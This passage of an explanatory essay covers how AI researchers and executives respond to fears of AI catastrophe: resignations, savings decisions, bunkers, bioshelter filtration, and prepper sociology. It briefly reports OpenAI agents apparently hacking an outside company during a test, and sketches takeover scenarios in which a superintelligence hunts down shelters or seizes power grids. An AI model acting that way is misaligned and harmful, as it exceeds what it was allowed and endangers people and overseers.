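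A bunker would be a weak defense against a government. The scientists' own government could cut off the electricity or arrest them on their way to work, and a hostile one could bomb the site. The AI would probably be running in data centers elsewhere. Sutskever may have meant something closer to a guarded laboratory. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, used the word in that sense in a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. He thought it "kind of insane" that such work happened on the MacBooks of engineers in San Francisco and not in "a bunker in the desert", as in the Manhattan Project. But the US government ran that project, so its scientists had little reason to fear a raid by their own government.

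There is no known report of a site, budget or construction for the bunker, though a company that had built one to hide from governments would probably not announce it. Sutskever resigned in May 2024. In early September 2026 OpenAI told reporters that its latest model represented AGI, so by the company's own account the point he had in mind has arrived. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI dropped the idea when Sutskever left, if it was ever more than a remark.

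### The people Business Insider interviewed

In August 2025 Rob Price published interviews in Business Insider with people who were rearranging their lives because they expected AGI soon. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* summarizes what eight of them said. An AI researcher whom Price calls "Henry" estimated about a 50 percent chance that AI would become advanced enough to threaten humanity within a few years. He wanted to build a bioshelter with a three-year supply of food because he feared germs that AI might create or help someone create.

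Henry's 50 percent is the chance that AI becomes a threat, not the chance that it kills him. To decide whether the shelter is worth its price, he would also need the chance that the threat takes the form of a germ and the chance that the shelter saves him from it. If those were, for illustration, 10 and 50 percent, the shelter would have a 2.5 percent chance of saving his life (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5), which is worth $250,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million. So the plan makes sense given Henry's beliefs, and would even if his 50 percent were several times too high.

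Two of the others sell protection. Ulrik Horn founded Fønix, which offers bioshelters for $39,000 and planned its first deliveries for 2026. He expected that within five to ten years AI would be able to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. James Norris has built what he calls a survival sanctuary at an undisclosed location in Southeast Asia and helps other people set up their own. He also campaigns for a global organization to oversee AGI, and for a halt to advanced AI until its developers can prove it safe. His campaigning suggests that he isn't only after customers, but he and Horn, like Bob Rutz with his lots in the Ozarks, get more business when more people are afraid.

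The rest talked about money, work and leisure. Massey Branscomb, a hedge fund executive, thought freelancers were especially at risk and that people should become core members of an important firm, because jobs lost to AI would not come back. Jason Liu, a former software engineer working as an AI consultant, had taken up jiu-jitsu and ceramics and thought AGI would free people to enjoy themselves. However, Liu had left engineering because of chronic hand strain, so his new life is poor evidence of how forecasts about AI change people's behavior. Price's article also mentioned the idea that charm and good looks will matter more than intelligence in attracting a partner once AI does much of the thinking.

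Only two of these eight people, Henry and Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken, did AI research for a living. Henry had a plan for a shelter, and Bricken had changed how he saved money. Price sought out people who had changed their lives, so the interviews cannot show how many of the interviewees' colleagues had done nothing.

### Saving less or saving faster

Bricken said on a podcast that he had stopped saving for retirement. He found it hard to imagine the money sitting in an account until he was 60, when everything would look completely different. Haroon Choudery, a former data integrity analyst at Facebook, instead believed he had only a few years to build wealth for himself and his children before AGI made work like his irrelevant. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who doubts the more sensational predictions, had slightly increased his savings because of AI.

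The Atlantic reported in 2025 on two more people without retirement savings plans, both of whom lead nonprofits that work to prevent an AI catastrophe. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, was not saving for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on such savings, if people were still here.

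These people disagree more about what will happen to money than about how fast AI will improve. A pension is useless if everyone dies or machines make everyone rich, but savings may be all a person has if AI pushes wages down while rent and food still cost money. Someone who finds both kinds of outcome plausible has reason to consider both when deciding whether to save.

A simple model shows how much the fear of extinction alone should change saving. Suppose a person divides a sum between spending now and spending in old age, and values every doubling of spending equally. If *p* is the chance that the savings will be of any use, the best share to save, *s*, is the one that maximizes

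*ln(1 − s) + p × ln(s)*, which gives *s = p ÷ (1 + p)*.

| Chance that savings will be useful in old age | Best share to save |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 73% | 42% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the money will never matter should still save two-thirds as much as before. Saving nothing is right only for a person who is practically certain it won't matter, as Soares seems to be. The model is crude, and it leaves out the chance that the saver will lose their job to AI, which is a reason to save more.

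Bricken's stated reason had as much to do with waiting until 60 as with saving in general, and the wait is the stronger argument. Withdrawals from American retirement accounts before age 59½ usually incur a 10 percent penalty, so anyone who expects an upheaval within five years has a reason to keep savings accessible. An early employee of an AI company may also own shares worth far more than a retirement account, and such an employee risks little by skipping the account.

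The mistake would also be easier to recover from if the person noticed it early. Someone who skips three yearly retirement payments of $10,000, starting at age 30, will have about $124,000 less at 60, assuming a return of 5 percent a year after inflation. That is a substantial loss, but it would not ruin their old age. Someone who keeps expecting the end in three years and skips payments until 45 would be in much more financial trouble.

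Thorstad told Price that such forecasts persist because Silicon Valley has many groups of very intelligent, like-minded people who live and work together, read the same forums and listen to the same podcasts. Once they are deeply committed to an extreme view of AI, he said, they find it hard to give up. His explanation fits what is known about the shared houses and forums around AI safety, but it does not show that the view is wrong, since people who study the same evidence also tend to agree.

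### Coxon's resignation

Far more AI researchers talked publicly about extinction in September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had studied mathematics and specialized in the stage of training in which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. He had been at Anthropic for four months, so any longer period credited to him must include his earlier work at OpenAI.

Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts earnest. But he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperformed people across many tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He told the Wall Street Journal that his colleagues used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the approach of models that improve themselves. He thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027. The Korea Daily's *AI developers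 resigning* (2026) says that he and his colleagues had been shocked by reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked an outside company during a test.

In his resignation post, Coxon also wrote that the builders of AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press were expressing fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports the responses of two senior colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who had publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, thought that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. A few days later, Coxon told the BBC that the people still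 at the companies were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports similar earlier estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had put it at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk had gone as high as 20 percent. Those estimates had no time limit, so Hubinger's, which covers only ten years, may well be more alarming.

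Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent risk over the decade, if spread evenly, means everyone on Earth already faces about 880 micromorts a month. Londoners would have faced fewer, about 700, after a nuclear strike in Ukraine, which was Samotsvety's trigger for leaving. Londoners could have gone to Wales, but a person who expects AI to kill all humans has nowhere to go, which may be why Coxon and Hubinger talked about slowing down and solving alignment instead of storing food. The estimate doesn't justify giving up on a pension either. If the risk stayed at 10 percent a decade, a 30-year-old would have a 73 percent chance of reaching 60, and should save 42 percent instead of 50 in the model above.

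### How much the warnings prove

Some critics saw the statements as marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a hoped-for valuation of $2 trillion, and warning that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Coxon's case is hard to explain this way. He told Axios' *Scoop* that employees had to stay six months before they owned any of their equity, and that he left after four. He still had equity in OpenAI, but attacking the whole industry and calling for a slowdown was unlikely to raise its price. Giving up shares in Anthropic shortly before its stock market debut is much better evidence of sincerity than a post on social media.

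Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less than the researchers who resigned. They may be just as sincere, since someone who thinks a disaster is likely can reasonably stay to work on preventing it. But neither a resignation nor a statement shows that the forecast is right. Edward Yourdon moved his household to New Mexico because he believed what he wrote about Y2K, and the widespread failures he warned of did not occur.

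The size of the audience proves even less. Coxon's post got more than 174 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike made nearly the same complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and 6.1 million people saw it. Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic in February 2026, and reached about a million. Lichtenberg points out that by September a majority of Americans had turned against data centers, so the public was more willing to listen. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

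The colleagues who backed Coxon were not independent witnesses either. Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton, who called the account "broadly accurate", all did safety research at the same company. They knew more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also heard each other's opinions every day. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter that July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, which a person can want without expecting extinction.

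Several researchers responded to their fear by leaving their jobs. Sharma left to study poetry. Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google DeepMind later in September, wrote that his team's goal was to make AI much cheaper and faster, and that he did not think this was good for people at present. He did not claim to be certain that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Leaving may ease a person's conscience, and it might slow the companies down if enough people did it, but it does not make the person who leaves any safer than anyone else.

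### The search for remote property

Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that some Anthropic employees were looking for remote property where they could set up private retreats. The Korea Daily's account of the report mentions this in its last sentence, along with laptop stickers reading "There is no going back to normal". The account's headline is about technology workers buying bunkers, but the article describes no purchases or bunkers. The article also does not give the number of employees or include a reply from the company.

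DoNews' *Anthropic员工秘密筹划AI失控避难预案* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese technology site, gives more detail. In this version, several early employees planned to buy land and build hidden shelters, and discussed doomsday scenarios in a private channel on the messaging service Slack. The item also presents the slogan on the laptop stickers as the group's creed. Anthropic supposedly replied that its more than 3,500 employees held a variety of views. According to a notice under the item, an AI model generated it automatically, so it is a lead for a reporter to follow up rather than evidence.

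It is therefore unknown how many people were looking, whether any of them bought land, and what Anthropic had to say about it. If Anthropic does have 3,500 employees, even ten with plans for a retreat would be fewer than 1 in 300.

Their motive is also uncertain. They may have feared AI itself, disorder from a large cyberattack, or people angry with AI companies. They may also have wanted a house in the country. Anthropic's early employees were about to become very rich, and newly rich people buy remote property in good times too. Reid Hoffman's comparison with vacation homes applies here as much as it did to billionaires in 2017.

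### Planning for a public revolt

Axios reported on October 9 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were "privately gaming out scenarios for a public and political revolt" after an AI catastrophe, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Execs Game Out 'Political Revolt' after a Catastrophic AI Event* (2026). The disaster they had in mind was most likely a cyberattack that knocked out something like banking or the internet, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event* (2026) adds that AI leaders thought a major incident was inevitable within 6 to 12 months.

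The "top executives" are unnamed, so these views can't be matched to particular people, and it is unclear whether all of them gave the same forecast. The coverage also became more dramatic as it spread. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) referred to "Pentagon-style war games". *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* (Common Dreams, 2026) quoted Senator Bernie Sanders's response that Congress must immediately pause advanced AI development. All these articles trace back to Axios, so they count as one report rather than five.

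Planning of this kind is like an airline rehearsing what to do after a crash, not like survivalism. A company whose product might cause a disaster would be careless not to think about how the public and Congress would react. The forecast is more interesting than the exercise because it has a deadline, between April and October 2027. Almost none of technology workers' other recent fears have one. But "major" is vague enough that people will be able to argue about whether the forecast came true.

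According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), several AI chief executives said in March that they were nervous about a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. Only 26 percent of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively. A ban would threaten the executives' companies, not their lives, so they would need lobbyists or a more popular product instead of stored food.

In 2023, Sutskever wanted to protect scientists from governments that might try to take their technology. On September 23, 2026, however, Altman and Dario Amodei asked the United Nations Security Council for an international coalition, led by the United States, to set safety standards for AI. The White House rejected the idea. Most of the researchers who spoke up in 2026 feared AI more than they feared governments, which gave them good reason to want governments involved.

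Violence by individuals is a separate danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) mentions that someone tried to kill Altman at his home that spring. Hours later, he publicly acknowledged that people's anxiety about AI was justified. Altman's list of fears in 2016 had not included an angry public, though Max Levchin's worried colleagues had talked about pitchforks.

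## What preparation could protect against if AI is the danger

Several writers who think AI might kill everyone still advise their readers to prepare. Norman (2026) explains why in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, written in reply to someone who had asked how to prepare for AI going badly wrong.

### Disasters that people can survive

On this argument, preparations are useless if AI kills everyone, because even the most luxurious bunker would fail, and unnecessary if life goes on much as before. They matter only in what Norman calls the "messy middle", when things go badly wrong but a prepared person still does better than an unprepared one. Examples are a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, cyberattacks on essential infrastructure, a rogue AI that does great damage online before people contain it, riots, and war.

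The numbers in this example are invented.

| Outcome over the next ten years | Chance | Chance it kills an unprepared person | Chance it kills a prepared person | Reduction in risk, in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Severe but survivable disaster | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1,000 |
| Life goes on | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

At $10 per micromort, preparing is worth $10,000. Norman suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on it, then going back to helping prevent a disaster. If the supplies cost $400 and the week is worth $2,000, the total cost is $2,400. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of a severe but survivable disaster is above 2.4 percent.

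Greater pessimism about AI can make supplies less valuable. If the chance that everyone dies rises to 50 percent and the other two chances shrink in proportion, the chance of the survivable disaster falls to 5.6 percent, and preparing is worth about $5,600. A person who is almost sure of extinction has little reason to prepare.

The argument identifies which disasters are worth preparing for, but it can't establish how likely they are or how much supplies would help. It also assumes that a survivable disaster will be the last one. Someone who survives a pandemic in 2028 but dies in an AI takeover in 2029 has gained only a year. Whether a disaster belongs in the first or second row also depends partly on the preparation. A family in the right shelter might survive a germ that killed everyone who breathed outdoor air, which is the case for building bioshelters.

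### A respirator, passwords and two weeks of food

Norman's shopping list is short because it includes only cheap items that are useful in many disasters. The main purchase is a reusable respirator with suitable filters, which costs about £20 to £40. It has to fit, so Norman tells readers to learn how to check the seal, preferably clean-shaven, and to expect others in the household to need different sizes. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that a mask of this kind keeps out about 99 percent of particles, lasts 20 years in storage, and could be used for six months without new filters.

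The list also includes one or two weeks of food, water, medicine and batteries. In a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, the food would soon run out. The respirator would then matter more than the stockpile, because it would let its owner go out for more food.

Norman recommends preparing for cyberattacks with a password manager, two-factor authentication, backups, and an agreement with relatives never to send money in response to an urgent message without first checking another way. These steps protect against fraud, including AI imitations of a relative's voice. They do little against an attack that shuts down a bank, which is close to what AI executives were reportedly preparing for in October 2026. Keeping some cash at home would help, but it isn't on Norman's list.

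### Where three advisers disagree

Norman recommends two longer guides: *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024) by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) by Zvi Mowshowitz. Norman agrees with about half of a third, *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) by John-Clark Levin, who researches the path to superhuman AI. The table also draws on the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with Todd, *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025).

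| | Todd | Mowshowitz | Levin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Save as much as possible; long-term debt at a fixed rate may pay off | Save almost as usual; no large debts except a mortgage | Spend sooner, but keep some emergency money |
| Health | Exercise, time with friends, perhaps a therapist | Good habits; avoid burnout and despair | Avoid motorcycles, hard drugs and drunk driving |
| Location | A safe place outside the city; citizenship of a country that AI will make rich | A house can tie its owner down | No advice |
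| Careers | Work very close to AI or very far from it | Keep your job for now and stay flexible | Build relationships and people skills |

Supplies play little part in preparing for danger from AI. Asked whether people should take steps such as stocking up on canned goods, Mowshowitz answered that there were none beyond those they should have taken anyway. Levin recommends copying data, such as family photos and unfinished novels, to drives with no internet connection.

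They disagree most about money. Levin argues that AGI will probably go very well or very badly, and that today's savings will matter little either way. Levin therefore thinks readers in their 30s or younger should usually spend a dollar now rather than after 2050, and should take the family trip to Italy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further and plans to have less money each year than the year before, according to the Chinese site Huxiu's translation of Rob Price's Business Insider article.

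Todd calls this way of thinking "death or abundance" and worries about the outcomes in between. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said AI could push down wages while making capital scarce, so money invested now might grow a hundredfold. That money might also buy things nobody can buy today, such as a longer life.

A hundredfold return is not in itself a reason to save more, because it also means that a small sum would be enough. In a more general version of the earlier saving model, savings grow a hundredfold and have a 90 percent chance of being useful. The best share to save, *s*, then maximizes *u*(1 − *s*) + 0.9 × *u*(100*s*), where *u* is the value a person gets from spending. That share depends almost entirely on how quickly each extra dollar becomes less valuable to a person as they spend more.

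| Value of each doubling of spending | Best share to save |
|---|---|
| Half as much as the doubling before | 9% |
| The same as the doubling before | 47% |
| 1.4 times as much as the doubling before | 99% |

For someone who mainly wants a comfortable life, the top row is realistic, and Levin is right. Someone who hopes to buy extra decades of life, or to give the money away, may be closer to the bottom row and should follow Todd's advice. This version also leaves out the risk of losing one's job to AI. When a reader raised this, Levin replied that most people have too little time left to save enough to live on permanently. That is probably true, but even five years of savings would help someone who lost their job.

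Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He thinks saving still makes sense because a normal future could happen, and that the penalty for emptying a retirement account early is modest. He recalls that the RAND Corporation's nuclear planners didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to use them, and thinks this may not have been so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. He also asks what people who borrow plan to do if their loans fall due in 2033 and the world is still there.

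The same forecast can lead people to take more or fewer risks with their health. Aella, a sex researcher with a large online following, told Price that she was exercising less and had tried hard drugs she would otherwise have avoided, because she thought everyone was going to die anyway. Huxiu's writer repeats a story, without a source, that young AI researchers have taken up smoking because AI will soon cure cancer. Levin argues for more caution. A 35-year-old on a motorcycle normally risks about 45 more years of life, but may be risking several times that if AI transforms medicine. Even if there is a 50 percent chance that AI soon kills everyone, a 50 percent chance of living to 200 gives the rider an expected 82 more years, which is still more than 45.

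Todd recommends having a place outside the city in case of a pandemic or nuclear war, and he was glad he had moved to the countryside early in COVID-19. He also recommends citizenship of the United States or a close ally, in case AI makes some countries very rich and they share the money with their own citizens. He had not followed this advice himself, and told the Future of Life Institute that he was too lazy to move to America.

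The most serious conflict in the career advice is moral. Todd points out that skills in improving and deploying AI are very well paid, but Mowshowitz thinks making AI more capable is about the worst thing a worried person can do, since it brings the danger closer. In 2023 Mowshowitz also recommended learning to code, which now looks like poor advice by Todd's test that AI improves fastest at tasks a computer can check.

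### How a bioshelter works

*Last Line of Defense* (December 2024), by Fønix founder Ulrik Horn, gives the most detailed public design for a bioshelter. Horn designed the shelter to protect against mirror bacteria. An immune system recognizes germs by molecules that fit its own, and mirror-image molecules would fit badly, so these bacteria might spread through people, animals, plants and soil with little to stop them. Horn thinks other defenses work better than a shelter against more ordinary pandemics that spread fast or stay hidden.

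The shelter is an inflatable plastic bubble with an airlock. A fan brings in filtered air faster than it can leak out, which keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside. Air flows outward through any small hole and carries germs away. The University of Minnesota paper *A positive pressure testing booth for sample collection* describes a booth that used the same principle during COVID-19. A health worker sat inside in filtered air and reached out to patients through built-in gloves.

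Wind can defeat this protection by pushing outside air in through the holes if a gust's pressure exceeds the extra pressure inside. That pressure is half the air's density times the square of the wind speed, so a gust of 13 meters per second (29 miles per hour) exerts about 100 pascals. Horn therefore wants owners to put the bubble inside a garage, barn or warehouse.

The filters are HEPA filters, dense mats of fibers that are standard in hospitals and clean rooms. Large particles run into the fibers, and very small ones jitter until they touch a fiber. The particles most likely to get through are about 0.3 micrometers across, roughly the size of a small bacterium. Horn assumes that each filter stops 99.95 percent of particles, so 1 in 2,000 gets through. If air passes through several filters in a row, the fractions that get through each one multiply.

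To work out how many filters a shelter needs, Horn assumes that outdoor air contains 10 million germs per cubic meter, as in the worst dust storms on record, and that each person breathes 40 cubic meters a day, about twice the normal maximum. In a year, four people would breathe 58,400 cubic meters, containing 584 billion germs before filtering. He wants at most a 1 percent chance that anyone inhales even one germ.

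| Filters in series | Share of germs that gets through | Germs four people would inhale in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 292 million |
| 2 | 1 in 4 million | 146,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 billion | 73 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 trillion | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 quadrillion | 0.00002 |

Four filters leave about a 4 percent chance of infection, and five easily meet the target. Horn rounds the requirement to a "14-log" reduction, meaning only 1 germ in 10¹⁴ may get through.

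However, people need much more fresh air than they breathe, because the air has to carry away the carbon dioxide they exhale. A resting adult exhales roughly 18 liters of it an hour, and keeping it near normal indoor levels takes about 750 cubic meters of fresh air per person per day, nearly 19 times Horn's figure. People would inhale no more germs, because the concentration indoors would stay the same, but nearly 19 times as many would enter and could land on food. About 0.7 germs would enter in a year with four filters, while a fifth would reduce the chance of even one entering to about 1 in 2,900. A stronger fan and one more filter would therefore correct the mistake at little cost.

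### Why real protection would be lower

The calculation assumes that every filter works perfectly. Los Alamos scientists tested filters in series on plutonium dust, and Horn reports that the filters achieved a 12-log reduction on average and a 10-log reduction in the worst case. At 10 logs, the four residents would inhale about 58 germs a year. Horn thinks better filtering would reach 14 logs, but that is an extrapolation.

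Even a tiny leak would matter more than the number of filters. If one part in a billion of the air bypassed all of them, it would carry in nearly 600 germs a year. Horn would put the ducts inside the shelter and the fan at their inner end, so that a leaky duct sucks in clean air from the room. This doesn't help if the fan stops and the pressure drops, so he plans to have backup power and expects residents to do some repairs.

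Horn found no experiment that had tested positive pressure at this level of protection. A professor of clean-room engineering told him that no particle could get in against the flow. Horn's own estimate, in *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000*, supports this for small cracks, though he notes that it doesn't properly account for turbulence.

Entering and leaving the shelter is probably the weakest point. The best protective suit Horn found lets in 1 particle in 50,000. At his outdoor concentration, someone wearing it for an hour outside would inhale about 330 germs. Horn says an hour outside requires a 7-log reduction, which lets in 1 particle in 10 million, but the wearer would still inhale one or two germs. His own 1 percent standard requires about a 9-log reduction, or 1 particle in a billion. He suggests connecting shelters and vehicles with tunnels full of hydrogen peroxide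 vapor, which laboratories use when they move germ-free animals.

The residents also have to get rid of up to 50 liters of waste a day without letting anything flow back. Horn doesn't think heat can sterilize badly polluted water well enough over long periods, so he recommends a well into an old aquifer. One critic thought that mirror bacteria would do more harm by destroying crops than by infecting people, and that some existing antibiotics would still work against them. If so, a shelter would protect its residents from infection, the lesser danger, but their food would still run out.

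Another critic doubted that anyone could test such a shelter, since people are already covered in bacteria. Horn replied that testers could use harmless dust. Dust can reveal leaks, but proving a 14-log reduction would take more than 100 trillion particles outside and an instrument that could detect a single one inside. Horn compares the shelters to lifeboats and would consider it a success if 70 percent of them worked.

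### Henry's tent and the Fønix shelter

Henry, the researcher who feared an AI-made germ, planned a cheaper version. He would buy a ready-made pressurized tent, like those used for growing plants, stack several HEPA filters in front of the air intake, and fill the tent with supplies. He told Price it would probably cost less than $10,000, including three years of food, according to Huxiu. Henry also wanted to protect his family. At Horn's price of $1,200 per person per year, three years of food would cost $3,600 for one person and $14,400 for a family of four, which is more than the whole budget. He later decided to buy land in California and build something more permanent.

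Horn's plans have become much cheaper. In 2022, *Bioweapons shelter project launch* discussed a refuge that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A Fønix shelter holds up to four people and costs $39,000, but that price covers only the bubble and its air, water and waste systems. The table adds the cost of the other things a family would need for a year, using Horn's prices.

| Item | Cost for four people |
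|---|---|
| Fønix shelter | $39,000 |
| Solar panels and batteries, in a sunny climate | $12,000 |
| Food for a year | $4,800 |
| One protective suit | $2,000 |
| Hydrogen peroxide equipment for the entrance | $5,000 |
| Total | $62,800 |

That is $15,700 per person, excluding the well, furniture and heating. Horn's estimate is lower, at $7,733, because he counts only materials and puts six people in a less comfortable bubble. He hopes buyers will use the shelter as a guest room or weekend getaway in normal times, much as salesmen in 1961 advertised fallout shelters as hobby rooms.

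The network that funded AI safety also funded Horn's work. Horn thanks the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn. He planned to build and test a first unit in early 2025. By that summer Fønix had taken pre-orders, but there is no known public report of any of the deliveries due in 2026, and no known independent test. Jeff Kaufman, who had studied fallout maps in 2022, joined the company's board. He has written about do-it-yourself ways to test the air in clean rooms, but a test by him would not be independent because of his board seat.

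Horn wrote that he wanted to avoid fearmongering and "prepper marketing". Holistic News quotes the Fønix website as warning of "tools more powerful than nuclear weapons" and saying that "Fønix is the answer".

### Objections to private shelters

No bunker would stop a superintelligence that set out to kill everyone. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such an AI would find every bunker through records and satellite images, then break in, cut off the air or wait for the food to run out. The essay assumes that the AI already controls drones and power grids, so its conclusion follows almost by definition. The argument doesn't apply to a germ that terrorists make with AI's help. A commenter on *Apocalypse prepping*, a LessWrong guide, distinguishes an AI that sets out to kill everyone from one that takes most of the world's electricity without regard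 for people. Stored food might help people survive a while longer in the second case, though the commenter had little hope for people in rural hideouts in either case.

Horn agrees with critics who say that prevention should come first, but he works on shelters because they suit his skills better. The critics' objection applies only weakly to Norman's list, which takes a week, and much more strongly to a family shelter. For $62,800, a government could buy 1,256 respirators at $50 each. *The four pillars*, a biosecurity proposal, estimates that protecting between 12 and 45 million American workers would probably prevent infrastructure from collapsing. Respirators for 40 million would cost $2 billion, less than one B-2 bomber. Shelter owners would also benefit if, as Horn hopes, utility workers kept their electricity on.

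The founder of Bunker in Paradise, which sells shelters, wants to use money from the project to fund work on existential safety (*Introducing Bunker in Paradise*). This helps only if the customers would not otherwise have given the money to such work themselves, and most of them probably would not have.

Janne Korhonen objects that escape hatches for the rich weaken the motive to prevent a disaster. This could apply to private shelters too, though a buyer who read Horn's own list of uncertainties would not feel very safe. Investors in Horn's company have a more direct conflict of interest because, as he points out, demand for shelters and returns to shareholders will increase if mirror biology looks more likely to go wrong. He hopes to find investors who would donate those profits to biosecurity, and promises to let households copy the design for free.

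## What sociologists have found about people who prepare

Sociologists, anthropologists and geographers have spent long periods with preppers since the 1980s, but hardly any have studied technology workers. Their work is still useful because it suggests motives that people may not mention when a reporter asks why they bought land.

### Who the researchers met

The longest fieldwork is by Mitchell, the sociologist who quoted Mel Tappan's complaint about too many doctors and lawyers. In the United States, *Preparing for the unknown… unknowns* (Mills, 2018) tested the common belief that preppers are certain the apocalypse is near. Bounds studied New Yorkers for *Bracing for the Apocalypse*. In Europe, Campbell, Sinclair and Browne followed online forums for *Preparing for a World without Markets*, and Barker also met British preppers in person for *How to survive the end of the future* (2019).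 The geographer Bradley Garrett toured shelters and interviewed their builders for *Bunker*.

| Study | People studied | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | Survivalists in eight US states and two Canadian provinces | Took part in meetings, conferences and training camps over 17 years |
| Mills | 39 preppers in 18 US states, in 2014 | Recorded interviews and visits, typically of three or four days |
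| Campbell and colleagues | Members of three European forums, in 2017 | Read more than 1,000 discussion threads and interviewed seven people |
| Barker | British preppers | 18 interviews, over a dozen meetings and training weekends, and five online groups |
| Bounds | New York City preppers, some of them in an organized network | Extended fieldwork |
| Garrett | Preppers and bunker developers on four continents | Site visits and interviews |

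None of these samples is random. One group leader told Barker that studying such secretive people was "like counting ghosts". Researchers therefore mostly meet preppers who use websites, join groups or have something to sell. Klinke, reviewing *Bunker*, remarked on how many property developers Garrett had met. These developers are not typical preppers. One of them, Robert Vicino, charged $25,000 for a bunker.

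### Stories in which the supplies are enough

Mitchell found that survivalists mostly talk, making up detailed stories about economic collapse, invasion or disaster in which they need the tools and skills they already have. People who hoard valuables expect a financial crisis, people with guns expect marauders, and people with shelters expect fallout. Mitchell therefore thought survivalism was optimistic. In his view, modern life offers plenty to buy but few chances to make anything that matters, and imagining a disaster lets people test themselves. He thought survivalists want someone to listen to their stories and "don't want to be right".

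This description fits the programmers who debated in 1998 whether dog meat is edible. It fits AI researchers less well, because they already have difficult, absorbing work and may think it is the most important work in the world. It also doesn't fit people who buy their preparations ready-made, such as a $3 million furnished apartment in a missile silo, because they have very little left to build.

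Mitchell also noticed that survivalists choose dangers that are neither trivial nor hopeless, so that their preparations seem both necessary and sufficient. Norman's "messy middle" of AI disasters is almost the same idea, but Mitchell's survivalists expected the disasters they were equipped for, whereas a person can accept Norman's argument and still think extinction is more likely than a survivable disaster. Evan Hubinger's public warning that AI may kill everyone does not fit the pattern Mitchell described, because no stockpile would help.

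### Many moderate fears

Mills stayed with prepper families, looked through their stores and helped them butcher livestock. He found that most had enough food for a few months at most, and only one married couple had a bunker. One prepper, Ray, expected the authorities to repair most damage within a few months. Ten of the 39 preppers described prepping as an insurance policy, and another compared it to wearing a seat belt. Before Mills's fieldwork, some academics had described preppers as eagerly awaiting total collapse, based partly on the television series *Doomsday Preppers*.

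Mills's preppers typically named several dangers, such as terrorism, disease, war, a power grid failure and an economic collapse, and did not think any one of them particularly likely. But small risks add up, as Edward Yourdon had argued about Y2K. The argument works better for the preppers than it did for Yourdon, because the same stored food is useful in several different disasters.

Everyone in the sample said that news coverage of earlier disasters had influenced their decision to start preparing, and they mentioned Hurricane Katrina most often. Without being asked, 32 of them brought up Ebola and the Islamic State, the biggest disaster stories of that year. Official advice was also an influence, and a man called Zack reasoned that if the government was telling people to prepare, it might not be a bad idea.

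This is good evidence of where preppers get their fears, but weaker evidence of why they prepare. Two-thirds of Americans were worried about Ebola that October, but most of them did not start storing months' worth of food. Mills acknowledges that his study cannot explain why some people prepare and others don't.

The executives Evan Osnos interviewed resemble Mills's sample more than their wealth would suggest, because they also worried about several familiar dangers at once. Sam Altman's fear of a synthetic virus drew on a widely reported laboratory experiment. But Altman also had land in Big Sur, which goes far beyond storing a few months of food in a spare bedroom. Unlike Mills's preppers, the programmers who prepared for Y2K feared one event on a known date and had learned about it at work.

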